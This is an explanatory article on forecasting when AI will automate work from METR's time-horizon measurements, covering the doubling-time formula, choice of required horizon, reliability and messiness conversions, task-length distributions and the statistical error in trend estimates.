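# Forecasting when work will be automated from task lengths and capability trends

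## How a task length and a growth trend give a date

One way to forecast when AI systems will be able to do a given kind of work is to start with how long its tasks take people. A forecaster chooses a target, the task length that AI systems would have to handle for the work to count as automated. The forecaster then finds the length that the best systems can handle now and calculates when it would reach the target if it kept growing at its recent rate.

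Most of the measurements come from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and most concern software. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) reported in METR's first paper on the subject, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, that the length of software task leading systems could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Turning such a trend into a date takes one line of arithmetic, but forecasters can get dates years apart using defensible inputs.

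### Task length, time horizon and doubling time

*Task length*, also called human time, is the time a skilled human needs to complete a task. In five examples from Kwa and colleagues, a person takes 3 seconds to pick the shell script out of four file names, 1 minute to look up a simple fact on Wikipedia, 9 minutes to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, 56 minutes to write a script that converts data from one format to another, and 8 hours to speed up a trading tool with custom code for graphics processors. Task length does not include the AI system's own running time, which is usually several times shorter, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the organisation updates its results. METR treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than as one long task, because a thousand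 people could divide them up.

A task's length depends heavily on who does it. Kwa and colleagues compared how long METR's programmers and outside contractors took to resolve real issues from one of METR's code repositories. One issue took the programmer who maintained the code 5 minutes and the contractor 81. Over the whole set, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. METR's published task lengths are closer to the contractors' times, because they describe how long a task takes a competent person who is new to the project.

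A *time horizon* is the task length at which an AI system succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. METR estimates it by fitting a curve of success against task length and finding where the curve crosses that probability. A system with a 50% horizon of two hours has a predicted 50% chance of succeeding at a task that takes a person two hours. The chance varies between tasks of similar length. METR reports that GPT-5, which had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at roughly a third of tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A system's 80% horizon is shorter than its 50% horizon, by a factor of four to six in the 2025 paper.

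The *doubling time*, D, is the calendar time in which the time horizon doubles. With a doubling time of four months, a two-hour horizon becomes a four-hour horizon after four months and a 16-hour horizon after a year. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives a doubling time of seven months since 2019, which may have shortened to four months in 2024.

The *required horizon*, R, is the time horizon a system must reach for a given automation milestone to count as met. A forecaster has to choose or guess R, since nobody measures it.

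### The formula

Call the current horizon H0. If the horizon doubles every D months, then after t months it stands at

H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/D).

The waiting time T is the value of t at which H(t) equals R. Dividing both sides by H0 gives 2^(T/D) = R/H0, and taking the logarithm to base 2 gives T/D = log2(R/H0). So

T = D × log2(R/H0).

The logarithm, n = log2(R/H0), is the number of doublings still needed, and the formula multiplies that number by the time each doubling takes.

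In this example, H0 is 16 hours, R is 167 hours and D is 4 months. METR has warned since May 2026 that its measurements are unreliable above 16 hours, and a full-time employee works about 167 hours in a month. Three doublings would take the horizon from 16 hours to 128, and a fourth would take it to 256. Reaching 167 hours, which is 10.4 times the starting horizon, takes 3.38 doublings, or 13.5 months. Counted from the start of December 2026, the horizon would reach 167 hours in the middle of January 2028.

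This is an illustration, not a forecast, and the month is its least well-supported input. Kwa and colleagues chose it as their target for two reasons. First, they argued that a system able to match experts on month-long tasks could write large applications, found companies and make scientific discoveries. Second, new employees become worth their wages after roughly a month, so a system with a one-month horizon might pick up the background knowledge that an employee does. Both reasons suggest that something important happens at around a month, but neither comes from a study of how long the tasks in any particular job take.

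The formula gives a date close to the one METR published. The best system in the 2025 paper, OpenAI's o3, had a horizon of 110 minutes, and the fitted doubling time was 207 days. Growing from 110 minutes to 167 hours takes 6.5 doublings, or 3.7 years, so a forecast starting in April 2025 gives the end of 2028. Kwa and colleagues put their central estimate in mid-2029. Their date is later because they extended the fitted line, and o3 was above it.

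H0 and R must be in the same units, and a mismatch is easy to miss. Suppose a forecaster states R in the hours of an experienced employee but takes H0 from METR's contractor-like hours. The forecast then omits the factor of 5 to 18 between the two kinds of worker, which equals 2.3 to 4.2 doublings. At four months per doubling, that is an error of 9 to 17 months, as large as the whole waiting time in the illustration. H0 must also match the milestone's reliability. If the milestone requires success 80% of the time, H0 must be the 80% horizon, and starting from a figure five times shorter adds about nine months.

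The formula also assumes that every doubling takes the same time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same difficulty. Between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, tasks barely get harder for AI systems as they get longer. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Elsewhere in the data, difficulty rises close to evenly with the logarithm of human time, which is roughly the condition for counting doublings. Starting the count at 16 hours avoids the range where difficulty barely rises, but METR does not trust its own measurements beyond that point, so the count assumes that difficulty keeps rising evenly.

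### Why the answer is a distribution

If the milestone requires a working year (2,000 hours) instead of a working month, R/H0 becomes 125, the number of doublings rises to 7.0, and the wait at four months per doubling becomes 27.9 months. If the doubling time is also seven months instead of four, the wait grows to 48.8 months and the date moves to December 2030.

| Required horizon | D = 4 months | D = 7 months |
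|---|---|---|
| 167 hours (3.4 doublings) | 13.5 months | 23.7 months |
| 2,000 hours (7.0 doublings) | 27.9 months | 48.8 months |

The wait grows with the logarithm of R, so each doubling of R adds one doubling time, D. Raising the target from a month of work to a year multiplies R by twelve but only about doubles the wait. The wait is also proportional to D, so increasing D from four months to seven adds ten months for the month-long target and 21 months for the year-long one. Uncertainty about either input therefore increases the effect of uncertainty about the other.

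The starting horizon is also uncertain. In a note on the limits of its measure, METR (2026) said the error bars on a system's horizon are usually about a factor of two in each direction, and wider for recent systems. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A factor of two is one doubling, so it shifts the dates in the table's fast column by four months in either direction.

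A forecaster who published a single date from that table would be treating one guess about R and one about D as known. Instead, the forecaster can assign probabilities to the possible values of R and D and calculate the probabilities of the resulting dates.

A *percentile* is the value below which a quantity falls with a given probability. If a forecaster sees a 10% chance that a milestone arrives before January 2028, then January 2028 is the 10th percentile of that forecast. The *median* is the 50th percentile, the value with even odds on either side. For METR's five example tasks, the median length is 9 minutes, while the average is 109 minutes because the 8-hour task makes up most of the total. Large values routinely pull up the average in this way when a quantity ranges from seconds to months, so the median describes it better.

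An *80% interval* runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile. Kwa and colleagues' 80% interval for when the horizon will reach one month is mid-2028 to mid-2030. It reflects noise in their data and choices in their method, but they say most of their uncertainty comes from possible changes to the trend and from how well their tasks represent real work.

A *lognormal distribution* describes a positive quantity whose logarithm follows the normal, bell-shaped curve. *Beyond The Last Horizon*, a post by AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, gives an example. One of the group's experts described the horizon needed for a superhuman coder (roughly, an AI system that codes at least as well as the best humans) as a lognormal with an 80% interval from 16 to 4,000 hours. The median is 253 hours, or about six weeks of work, which is about 16 times the lower end and a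 sixteenth of the upper end. This is far below the interval's midpoint of about 2,000 hours. The mean is much higher than the median, at around 2,600 hours, because the distribution has a long right tail. A lognormal is convenient here because the formula uses only the logarithm of R, so if R is lognormal and H0 is fixed, the number of doublings follows a normal distribution.

### Where the yardstick comes from

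Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used the phrase "effective horizon length" in a different sense in the work she announced as *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020). She meant the amount of data, in subjective seconds, that a model must process before one can tell whether a small change to it has made it better or worse. This is a property of a training problem, and she used it to estimate how much computation training would take, on the way to a forecast with a median of 2050, as *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) recounts. The present meaning is closer to that of Ngo (2023), who proposed in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* to grade artificial general intelligence (AGI) by human time. A "t-AGI" is a system that beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t. A one-second AGI would recognise whether a sentence is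 grammatical, a one-hour AGI would sit exams and diagnose patients, and a one-month AGI would found a startup. In the comments, Ngo made a rough forecast of the kind described above. He put current systems at one second, counted about 10,000 seconds in a day, guessed at a tenfold gain every year and a half, and concluded that coherent work over several days was six or seven years off. His guess amounts to a doubling time of 5.4 months, between the two figures METR later reported, though he called it a ballpark that he could be persuaded to double or halve. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues at METR measured the task lengths that AI systems could handle. They replaced "most cognitive tasks" with 170 software and research tasks, most of which they had timed people doing, and replaced beating the experts with a probability of success. Their measure is more precise than Ngo's but narrower, and they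 warn that a one-month horizon on software tasks is not the same as his one-month AGI.

### Capability and handover

T is the time until an AI system *can* complete tasks of a given length at a given success rate. People may actually hand the work over at a different time, and much confusion about these forecasts comes from mistaking one time for the other.

METR warns that a 50% time horizon of some number of hours does not mean that people can delegate every shorter task. Where errors are serious and hard to spot, a task may be worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. Doubling the horizon also does not mean doubling the amount of automation, because a system that needs human help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure will then take more labour to fix.

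The tasks are also tidier than jobs. METR scored its longer tasks on 16 signs of messiness, such as a changing environment or scarce resources. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that the average was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. METR has since moved towards messier work in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). This update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none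 of the evaluations useful.

Evidence from inside companies supports this. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the benchmark trend with data that OpenAI and Google released on their own use of AI. He finds that the 80%-success horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. He concludes that the charts mislead about present capabilities as well as future growth. This is a stronger claim than saying adoption is slow, because it concerns what the systems can do on real work. A forecaster who accepts it has to change R or D, not just add a delay at the end.

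The AI Futures Project accounted for both problems. Its in-house forecaster, Eli Lifland, allowed for a required horizon as long as 1,200 years, reasoning that a system might need an absurdly long horizon on METR's tasks before it could manage a few months of real work. At 2,000 working hours a year, reaching that horizon from 16 hours takes only about 17 doublings, or a little under six years at four months each. The group also added a separate term for the time between a company having a system and releasing it to others. This delay adds to T, and a faster doubling time does not shorten it.

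## What the task-length distribution describes

The distribution over task lengths that runs up to Lifland's 1,200 years describes what one forecaster believes about R. Other authors use the same kind of curve, often a lognormal over hours of human time, to describe the mix of short and long tasks in a job. Because the two distributions describe different things, a forecaster cannot use one in place of the other.

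*Spread across tasks* is the variation in length among the tasks that make up a job. A programmer might fix a typo in two minutes and spend three months replacing a database, and more research would not reduce that variation. *Threshold uncertainty* is the forecaster's uncertainty about the required horizon, R, which the method assumes has one true value for a given milestone.

As the horizon grows, the spread across tasks gives the share of the work that systems can do at each date, while threshold uncertainty gives the probability that a milestone has been met by then. In *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the forecast behind *AI 2027*, co-author Nikola Jurkovic's 80% interval for the horizon needed for a superhuman coder ran from 16 to 4,000 hours. When the horizon reaches 128 hours, 38% of his distribution lies below it, so he should see a 38% chance that superhuman coders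 are possible. If a survey of a job's tasks had produced the same curve, the 38% would mean that systems could do 38% of the tasks and people were still needed for the rest.

The two distributions also respond differently to evidence. If the horizon reaches 128 hours and superhuman coders have clearly not arrived, Jurkovic can rule out every value of R below 128 hours, and the median rises from about 250 hours to about 730. The distribution of task lengths in a job does not shift in this way, because learning that systems can do the short tasks gives no new information about how many long ones there are.

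### Counting tasks and counting hours

Suppose the tasks in a job have lognormally distributed lengths, with a median m of 1 hour and a standard deviation s of 3 doublings. About two-thirds of them then take between 7.5 minutes and 8 hours. Suppose also that a system with horizon H completes every task shorter than H and fails at every longer one. The share of tasks it covers is

share of tasks = Φ(log2(H/m) / s),

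where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. An 8-hour horizon is 3 doublings above the median, or one standard deviation, so it covers Φ(1), about 84% of the tasks.

An 8-hour horizon covers a much smaller share of working hours than of tasks. To count hours, a forecaster weights each task by its length, which multiplies the lognormal density by 2^x, where x is the task's distance from the median in doublings. The result is another lognormal with the same standard deviation, s doublings, and a median s² × ln 2 doublings higher. With s = 3, the shift is 6.2 doublings, and the median of the hour-weighted distribution is 75 hours. Half of all working time goes to tasks longer than 75 hours, even though fewer than 2% of tasks are that long. An 8-hour horizon is 3.2 doublings below this median and covers about 14% of the hours.

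Covering 90% of the tasks requires a horizon of about 14 hours, while covering 90% of the hours requires one of about 1,100 hours. The gap is the same 6.2 doublings, or 25 months at four months per doubling. Two forecasters who agree on H0, D and every task in the job can therefore differ by about two years if one counts tasks and the other counts hours. With a 16-hour horizon that doubles every four months, systems would cover 91% of the tasks at the start and 99% a year later. Their share of the hours would rise from 23% to 60% in that year and reach about 90% after two years.

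Real systems' success rates fall gradually as tasks get longer, rather than dropping from 100% to zero at some limit. METR models this decline with a logistic curve. If a system's 80% horizon is one-fifth of its 50% horizon, a typical gap in METR's data, each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success (the natural log of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by about 0.6. Averaging that curve over the job's tasks changes all four results.

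| | Sharp cut-off | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks covered by an 8-hour horizon | 84% | 76% |
| Share of hours covered by an 8-hour horizon | 14% | 22% |
| Horizon that covers 90% of tasks | 14 hours | 42 hours |
| Horizon that covers 90% of hours | 1,100 hours | 3,200 hours |

The share of tasks falls because the system now fails at some short tasks, and the share of hours rises because it now succeeds at some long ones. The rise in hours overstates how useful the system is, because the table leaves out the time someone must spend finding out which long attempts worked. Reaching 90% by either count takes about 1.5 more doublings, or six months longer, than it did with the sharp cut-off.

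The horizon needed to cover a given share of the hours is also very sensitive to s. With the median still at 1 hour and a sharp cut-off, covering 90% of the hours requires a horizon of 40 hours if s is 2 doublings and 76,000 hours, or 38 working years, if s is 4. If a forecaster defines the milestone as "90% of the hours in this job", uncertainty about the spread of task lengths therefore makes the threshold uncertain too. The 38-year figure also shows that the lognormal fits poorly at long task lengths, because nobody's job contains many tasks that long. People break long projects into parts, and whether a three-month project counts as one task or sixty depends on whether someone can specify and check the parts separately.

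### Does task complexity have an upper limit?

Economists face the same problem with the upper tail. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Korinek and Suh rank human tasks by computational complexity and assume that machines can do every task below a threshold, the automation index, which rises over time. This is the sharp cut-off described above, with complexity in place of human time.

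Korinek and Suh consider two shapes for the distribution. If task complexity has no upper bound, some tasks always remain above the threshold. If complexity is bounded, because the human brain's computational capacity is finite, the threshold eventually passes the most complex task and all tasks are automated. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) summarises the scenarios they built from these two shapes. In the business-as-usual scenario, complexity follows a Pareto distribution, whose upper tail falls as a power of complexity and never ends, and the fraction of tasks not yet automated shrinks at a constant rate. Automation never finishes, but wages may still decline if it proceeds too quickly. The baseline AGI scenario has a bounded distribution and full automation within 20 years, and the aggressive scenario has a shorter tail and full automation within five. Korinek and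 Suh chose these two timescales to match the range the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton has given for when AGI will arrive.

If task lengths follow a Pareto distribution, the last part of a job can be slow to automate. Suppose the number of tasks longer than t hours falls as t^(−1.5). Each doubling of the horizon then divides the number of uncovered tasks by 2.8, but the hours in those tasks by only 1.4. If the horizon doubles every four months, the hours of work left for people halve every eight months and never reach zero.

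A milestone that requires *all* the tasks in a job therefore has a finite R only if task lengths are bounded. This is hard to establish from data, because it depends on the rarest and longest tasks. Forecasters can avoid the problem by specifying a share of the work instead, but the choice of share still matters. In the lognormal example with a sharp cut-off, raising the share from 90% of the hours to 99% multiplies the required horizon by nearly nine, which adds a year.

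### What labour-market tasks look like

For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected real data like the invented data in the worked example. They started from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of the work done in each occupation, and kept the tasks for which GPT-4 judged that a language model could save at least 10% of the time. GPT-5 wrote specific examples of these tasks. Workers with at least six months' experience in the occupation estimated how long each example would take a person and graded the answers of five language models, without being told that the answers came from AI. The results cover 12,078 examples of 6,648 tasks, 41 models and more than 60,000 grades.

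The median task takes 2.75 hours and the mean is 10.6 hours. A tenth of tasks take half an hour or less, and a tenth take 25 hours or more. A lognormal with this median and a standard deviation of about 2.2 doublings roughly fits the 10th and 90th percentiles, so the spread is somewhat narrower than in the worked example. Under that lognormal, a system that could complete every task up to 8 hours long and none longer would cover 76% of the tasks and 20% of the hours. Covering 90% of the hours would require a horizon of about 200 hours. These are hours per example, and converting them to hours of a working week would also require weighting each task by how often workers do it.

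Neither the sharp cut-off nor METR's curve describes these tasks well. Mertens and colleagues counted an answer as a success if a manager would accept it without edits. Each tenfold increase in task length lowered the log-odds of success by only 0.27, or 6.6 percentage points from the average success rate of 60%. When they fitted METR's data, the same increase in length lowered the log-odds by 1.08. They call METR's pattern a "crashing wave", because systems go quickly from failing at a given length to succeeding, and their own pattern a "rising tide", because success improves at all lengths together.

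With a curve this flat, counting hours instead of tasks makes little difference to a forecast. The median hour in the fitted lognormal belongs to a task about ten times longer than the median task, but models that succeed at 60% of the tasks still succeed at tasks making up roughly 53% of the hours. The flat curve also makes a required horizon nearly useless, because the length of task that systems can do depends almost entirely on the success rate the forecaster picks. At a slope of 0.27, moving from a 50% success rate to 80% means shortening the task by a factor of about 140,000.

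Doubling times become misleading for the same reason. Mertens and colleagues found that the task length at a fixed success rate doubled every 2.7 months, which is at the fast end of existing estimates. But because their curve is flat, that pace adds only 8 to 10 percentage points a year to the success rate. At METR's steeper slope, the same doubling time would add four times as much to the log-odds of success. They therefore prefer to track success rates directly, and project that models will do most of these tasks acceptably 88% to 97% of the time by 2030. They consider this the fast end of what to expect because it assumes that progress continues at its recent pace.

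Several explanations for the flat slope fail. When Mertens and colleagues dropped the shortest tasks from METR's data, the slope of that data barely changed, to 0.99. Errors in the workers' time estimates could account for the difference only if the typical estimate were off by a factor of 5.5. Curves fitted to individual models were also mostly flat. Mertens and colleagues favor the explanation that METR's software tasks are more deterministic. In a model they use to interpret the slope, success requires completing a chain of critical steps without a fatal error, and the slope is steep where longer tasks have disproportionately longer chains. The slope varies across occupations in a way that fits this explanation. It is 0.29 for computer and mathematical work, and in about half of the occupational groups it is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

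The study's design may be another reason. Each example fits in about 150 words and contains everything needed to solve it, and the models had to answer in no more than 700 words, without opening files or talking to anyone. These tasks leave out much of what makes a week-long task hard for a person, such as finding information and keeping many pieces consistent. The finding is good evidence about self-contained written work, but weaker evidence that a system can do a week of work as easily as an hour of it.

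### How forecasters choose a required horizon

No survey measures R for a milestone such as a superhuman coder, so forecasters choose a value by argument. METR chose one month partly on the grounds that new employees start to earn their wages at around that point. According to a source that Kwa and colleagues cite, onboarding can last from a few weeks to more than a year. Going from three weeks to a year takes four doublings, so at four months per doubling, this reasoning supports a range of forecast dates at least 16 months wide.

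Lifland first estimated the required horizon for real coding work, timed on the best humans with strong incentives. His estimate was 6 months, with an 80% interval from 1 week to 12 years. He reasoned that a system that could do six-month tasks fairly consistently should be able to automate large coding projects, and that anything under a week was very unlikely to be enough. He then converted this estimate into a horizon on METR's tasks and got 10 years, with an interval from 1 month to 1,200 years.

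He gave two reasons for going higher. METR's tasks leave out difficulties of real work, and he guessed that poor feedback was the most important of these. The people METR timed were also slower than the best humans would be, since they were competent but not always experts and did not know the codebases. However, some of METR's automatic scoring is harsher than a real employer would be, which was a reason for going lower.

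The conversion multiplies the median by 20, which adds 4.3 doublings, or 17 months at four months per doubling. It also raises the standard deviation from 3.6 doublings to 5.4. If the conversion factor is independent of the original estimate, its standard deviation must be about 4 doublings, which means Lifland was slightly less sure about how METR's tasks relate to real work than about the horizon that real work requires.

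Jurkovic's median was 1.5 months. He expected a system with a one-month horizon on METR's own definition to automate large parts of AI research and development with a little help from colleagues, and he thought 10 years was a sensible upper bound. He also noted that the people METR timed had a horizon of only about 90 minutes when scored as if they were AI systems, so a system might outperform humans at many coding tasks once its horizon exceeded that. This last argument is weak, because Kwa and colleagues considered the 90 minutes artificially low. Their payment scheme encouraged people to guess quickly or give up and move on to another task, and they would have expected something nearer to 8 hours.

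Lifland's median is 79 times Jurkovic's, a difference of 6.3 doublings or about 25 months. They wrote the forecast together and had the same data. In 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, cut his value from 3 years to 1. That shortens his forecast by 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months, without any change in how fast systems are improving.

Lifland and Jurkovic also tried a method that keeps R low and adds the missing difficulties as separate delays. A system first has to reach an 80% horizon of 8 to 1,000 hours on well-specified coding projects with tests provided. Lifland's median estimates then add 3 months for coping with very large codebases, 6 for working without ready-made feedback, 1.4 for handling several interacting projects, 1.7 for learning the specialised work of an AI company, 5.5 for difficulties he had not thought of and 6.9 for making the system fast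 and cheap enough. He put significantly more weight on this method than on the 10-year horizon because it states the gaps explicitly. This makes each guess easier to dispute, although most of the numbers are still intuitions. Adding these delays to a 10-year R would count most of the difficulties twice.

### Converting for reliability

A required horizon means little without a success rate, and Lifland and Jurkovic chose 80%. They argued that a system with the same mix of strengths as a human workforce might need a success rate a little under 50% on METR's tasks, while present systems, whose skills are more uneven, might need over 90%. They expected the first superhuman coders to be in between, and METR already published 80% horizons.

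In METR's paper, the 50% horizon is four to six times as long as the 80% horizon, a gap of 2 to 2.6 doublings. Kwa and colleagues could not confidently measure horizons at stricter success rates such as 95%, because that would take a very large set of tasks with almost no scoring errors. A forecaster who needs those horizons has to rely on a formula.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed a simple formula in 2025. Suppose a system has the same chance of a fatal error in every minute of human time that a task contains. Statisticians call this a constant hazard, and it implies that success decays like a radioactive substance, with the 50% horizon H as its half-life:

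p(t) = 2^(−t/H).

A system that succeeds half the time at two-hour tasks succeeds a quarter of the time at four-hour tasks and one time in 16 at eight-hour tasks. The horizon for any success rate p is H × log2(1/p), where H is the 50% horizon. The table shows how many times shorter each horizon is than the 50% horizon, both under this formula and on a logistic curve whose 80% horizon is one-fifth of its 50% horizon.

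| Required success rate | Constant hazard | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.1 (1.6 doublings) | 5 (2.3 doublings) |
| 90% | 6.6 (2.7 doublings) | 13 (3.7 doublings) |
| 98% | 34 (5.1 doublings) | 92 (6.5 doublings) |
| 99% | 69 (6.1 doublings) | 207 (7.7 doublings) |

With a doubling time of four months, requiring 98% reliability instead of 50% delays the date by roughly two years under either formula. Ord's model shows that small chances of error adding up over a long task are enough to cause such delays.

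However, the model does not fit METR's data very well. It predicts that the 50% horizon is 3.1 times the 80% horizon, while the observed ratio is 4 to 6. Mertens and colleagues describe a more general model, the Weibull model, which lets the hazard rise or fall as a task goes on. Matching a ratio of 5 requires a falling hazard, with the probability of success equal to 2^(−(t/H)^0.7).

The hazard might fall because systems recover from early mistakes. Kwa and colleagues read a sample of failed runs and found that 12 of 31 failures by an early GPT-4 model came from repeating an action that had already failed, compared with 2 of 32 for the later o1. The hazard might also fall simply because tasks differ in difficulty. If each task has its own constant hazard, the average success rate over easy and hard tasks declines more slowly than any single half-life would predict.

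Drew Nguyen and Fithian found evidence of such differences in repeated runs by the same system on the same task. If the outcome of each run were independent, with a probability determined only by the system and the length of the task, about 60% of these sets of runs would be all successes or all failures. In fact, 83% were. Much of what looks like chance at a given length is therefore a stable difference between the tasks a system can do and the ones it cannot. A company might reach 98% reliability well before the formulas predict, or much later, depending on which kind of tasks it has.

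### Converting for people and for messiness

The 5-to-18-fold gap in completion time between METR's contractors and the programmers who maintained the code was measured on four issues. The maintainers took 5 minutes on each of the first three and 20 minutes on the fourth. The contractors took 81, 69 and 93 minutes on the first three and 113 minutes on the fourth, where their work was not good enough to accept. They took 64 to 93 minutes longer than the maintainer on every issue, which looks more like a fixed amount of time spent getting to know the code than a constant multiple of the maintainer's time.

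If a newcomer needs an extra hour and a half, the correction for a month-long task is negligible. Larger projects take longer to learn, but even a full month of preparation before a month-long task would only double its length. That is one doubling, whereas the ratios imply 2.3 to 4.2. Lifland similarly noted that familiarity should matter less on long tasks, because there is time to acquire it. Four issues are too few to establish the pattern, but they give no reason to apply a factor of 18 to a task that takes months.

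AI systems resembled the contractors more than the maintainers. The simplest issue for a maintainer, adding comments to ten files, took under five minutes, but the systems failed at it in all 30 attempts. Contractor time predicted the systems' success reasonably well, but maintainer time did not, so it makes sense to keep H0 in contractor-like hours and convert R to match.

Messiness can similarly be converted into extra task length. Kwa and colleagues found that each extra point on METR's scale of 16 signs of messiness lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points from what the task's length would predict. On the logistic curve used above, where success is near 50%, that is equivalent to making the task about 1.5 times longer, or roughly half a doubling. A good research paper would score about 6 to 12 points higher than the average METR task, which is equivalent to 3 to 6.5 doublings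 and would multiply R by roughly 9 to 85.

Lifland's factor of 20 falls inside that range, although he reached it by judgment. The calculation is rough because it extrapolates well past the messiest tasks in the data, and because METR chose the 16 signs partly on its staff's expectation that they would trouble current systems. Kwa and colleagues also found that success rose about equally fast on messier and tidier tasks. Messiness therefore seems to add a fixed number of doublings, which supports raising R for messy work without changing D.

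### Equal ratios are not always equal steps

All these conversions assume that each doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty, but Nguyen and Fithian found that this is untrue between about 2 and 30 minutes. They estimated how hard each of METR's tasks was for AI systems from the pattern of successes, then fitted a flexible curve for how difficulty changes with human time, requiring only that the curve never fall. The curve predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's straight line did by all 12 measures they tried.

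The formula for T may need a correction to account for the curve. If f(t) is the difficulty of a task of length t, scaled so that a normal doubling adds 1, the number of doublings still needed is f(R) − f(H0). This equals log2(R/H0) only where f is linear in log t.

Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's ability without converting it into human time. Rescaled to the same axis, these abilities matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and better than Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons did. The smooth exponential on METR's chart may therefore mainly show growing ability, with hours as convenient labels for ability levels. A forecaster can extrapolate ability without using hours, but cannot compare it with an R stated in hours unless f is known at that length.

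METR's tasks stop at about 30 hours, and Fithian and Nguyen see no reason to assume that f stays straight beyond that. With H0 at 16 hours and Lifland's median of 20,000 hours for R, the formula gives 10.3 doublings, or 41 months at four months each. If difficulty rises half as fast beyond 30 hours, the wait is 22 months, and if it rises one and a half times as fast, the wait is 60 months. A forecaster cannot determine from the existing tasks which of these to use.

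## Estimating the growth trend and its error

Forecasters choose the required horizon by argument but estimate the current horizon and the doubling time from test results. They can therefore calculate an error for these two estimates, though the usual calculation leaves out most of the error.

### From test results to a doubling time

Kwa and colleagues ran each AI system on each task about eight times and scored every run as a success or a failure. For tasks with graded scores, they set the pass mark at human performance. For the eight-hour research engineering tasks, that was the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. They calculated a task's length as the geometric mean of the times people took to complete it successfully, except for 21 tasks whose lengths METR's researchers estimated.

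They then fitted a logistic curve to each system's results:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here t is the length of the task, p is the probability of success, and the fit estimates h and β. When t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero and p is 50%, so h is the system's 50% horizon. The value of β determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. Many tasks belong to families of similar tasks, so the fit weights each task by the inverse square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts four times as much as a single unrelated task, rather than 16 times.

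Finally, they plotted the logarithm of each horizon against the system's release date and fitted a straight line to the 12 leading systems. The slope of the line gives a doubling time of 207 days. The horizon doubled 11.7 times between GPT-2, which had a horizon of 2 seconds in 2019, and o3 in 2025.

The 95% interval around that figure, 166 to 240 days, comes from a *bootstrap*, which estimates how much a result depends on the particular sample by drawing new samples from the original one. The draws are made with replacement, so some items appear more than once and others not at all. METR draws task families, then tasks within each chosen family, then runs within each chosen task. It then repeats both fits on the new data set to get a new doubling time. The interval is the middle 95% of the doubling times from 10,000 rounds.

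The levels matter because similar tasks carry overlapping information. Repeated runs of one system on one task usually end the same way, so eight runs on one task give much less information than single runs on eight different tasks. A bootstrap that drew all the runs from one pool would give too narrow an interval.

### Errors that all systems share

The doubling time is known to within about 19%, but METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5's horizon runs from under two hours to over 20 hours, a range of 3.5 doublings. The doubling time is more certain because, as Kwa and colleagues explain, the errors in different systems' horizons are highly correlated. Tasks that take humans the same amount of time vary widely in difficulty for AI systems, so a test that happens to include tasks that are easy for AI raises every system's measured horizon, with less effect on the growth rate.

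The formula for the slope shows why such an error does little harm. If x_i is the release date of system i and y_i is the logarithm of its estimated horizon, the slope is

b = Σ(x_i − x̄) y_i / Σ(x_i − x̄)²,

where x̄ is the average release date. Adding the same error c to every y_i adds c × Σ(x_i − x̄) to the top of the fraction, and that sum is always zero. The shared error moves the whole line up or down without tilting it.

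An error shared by all the horizon estimates still affects a forecast date, because the forecast starts from H0. If all of METR's horizons are ten times too long, the true H0 is 3.3 doublings lower, and at 207 days per doubling the date should be almost two years later.

The cancellation also requires the error to be the same for old and new systems. GPT-2's horizon depends on tasks that take people seconds, and o3's on tasks that take hours, so an error that affects only the short tasks will change the slope of the trend line. This probably happened when Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real issues from open-source software projects. They got a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. The SWE-bench task lengths were guesses at how long an engineer with a few hours' experience of the code would need,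 and for the easiest issues those guesses were especially far below the times METR's contractors took. This makes the weaker systems' horizons too short and the estimated growth too fast. Resampling the tasks would not reveal the problem, because every new sample would contain the same bad guesses.

### What the one-month interval covers

Kwa and colleagues extrapolated the trend to estimate when models will reach a one-month horizon, and tested how that date responds to each source of noise separately. For each source, they made 10,000 random changes to the data, and each change produced a new trend line and a new date. They resampled the tasks, the runs and the models. They tried ten combinations of settings for the logistic fit, with and without the family weighting. They also multiplied every task length by a random factor, sized to match how much people's times on the same task vary.

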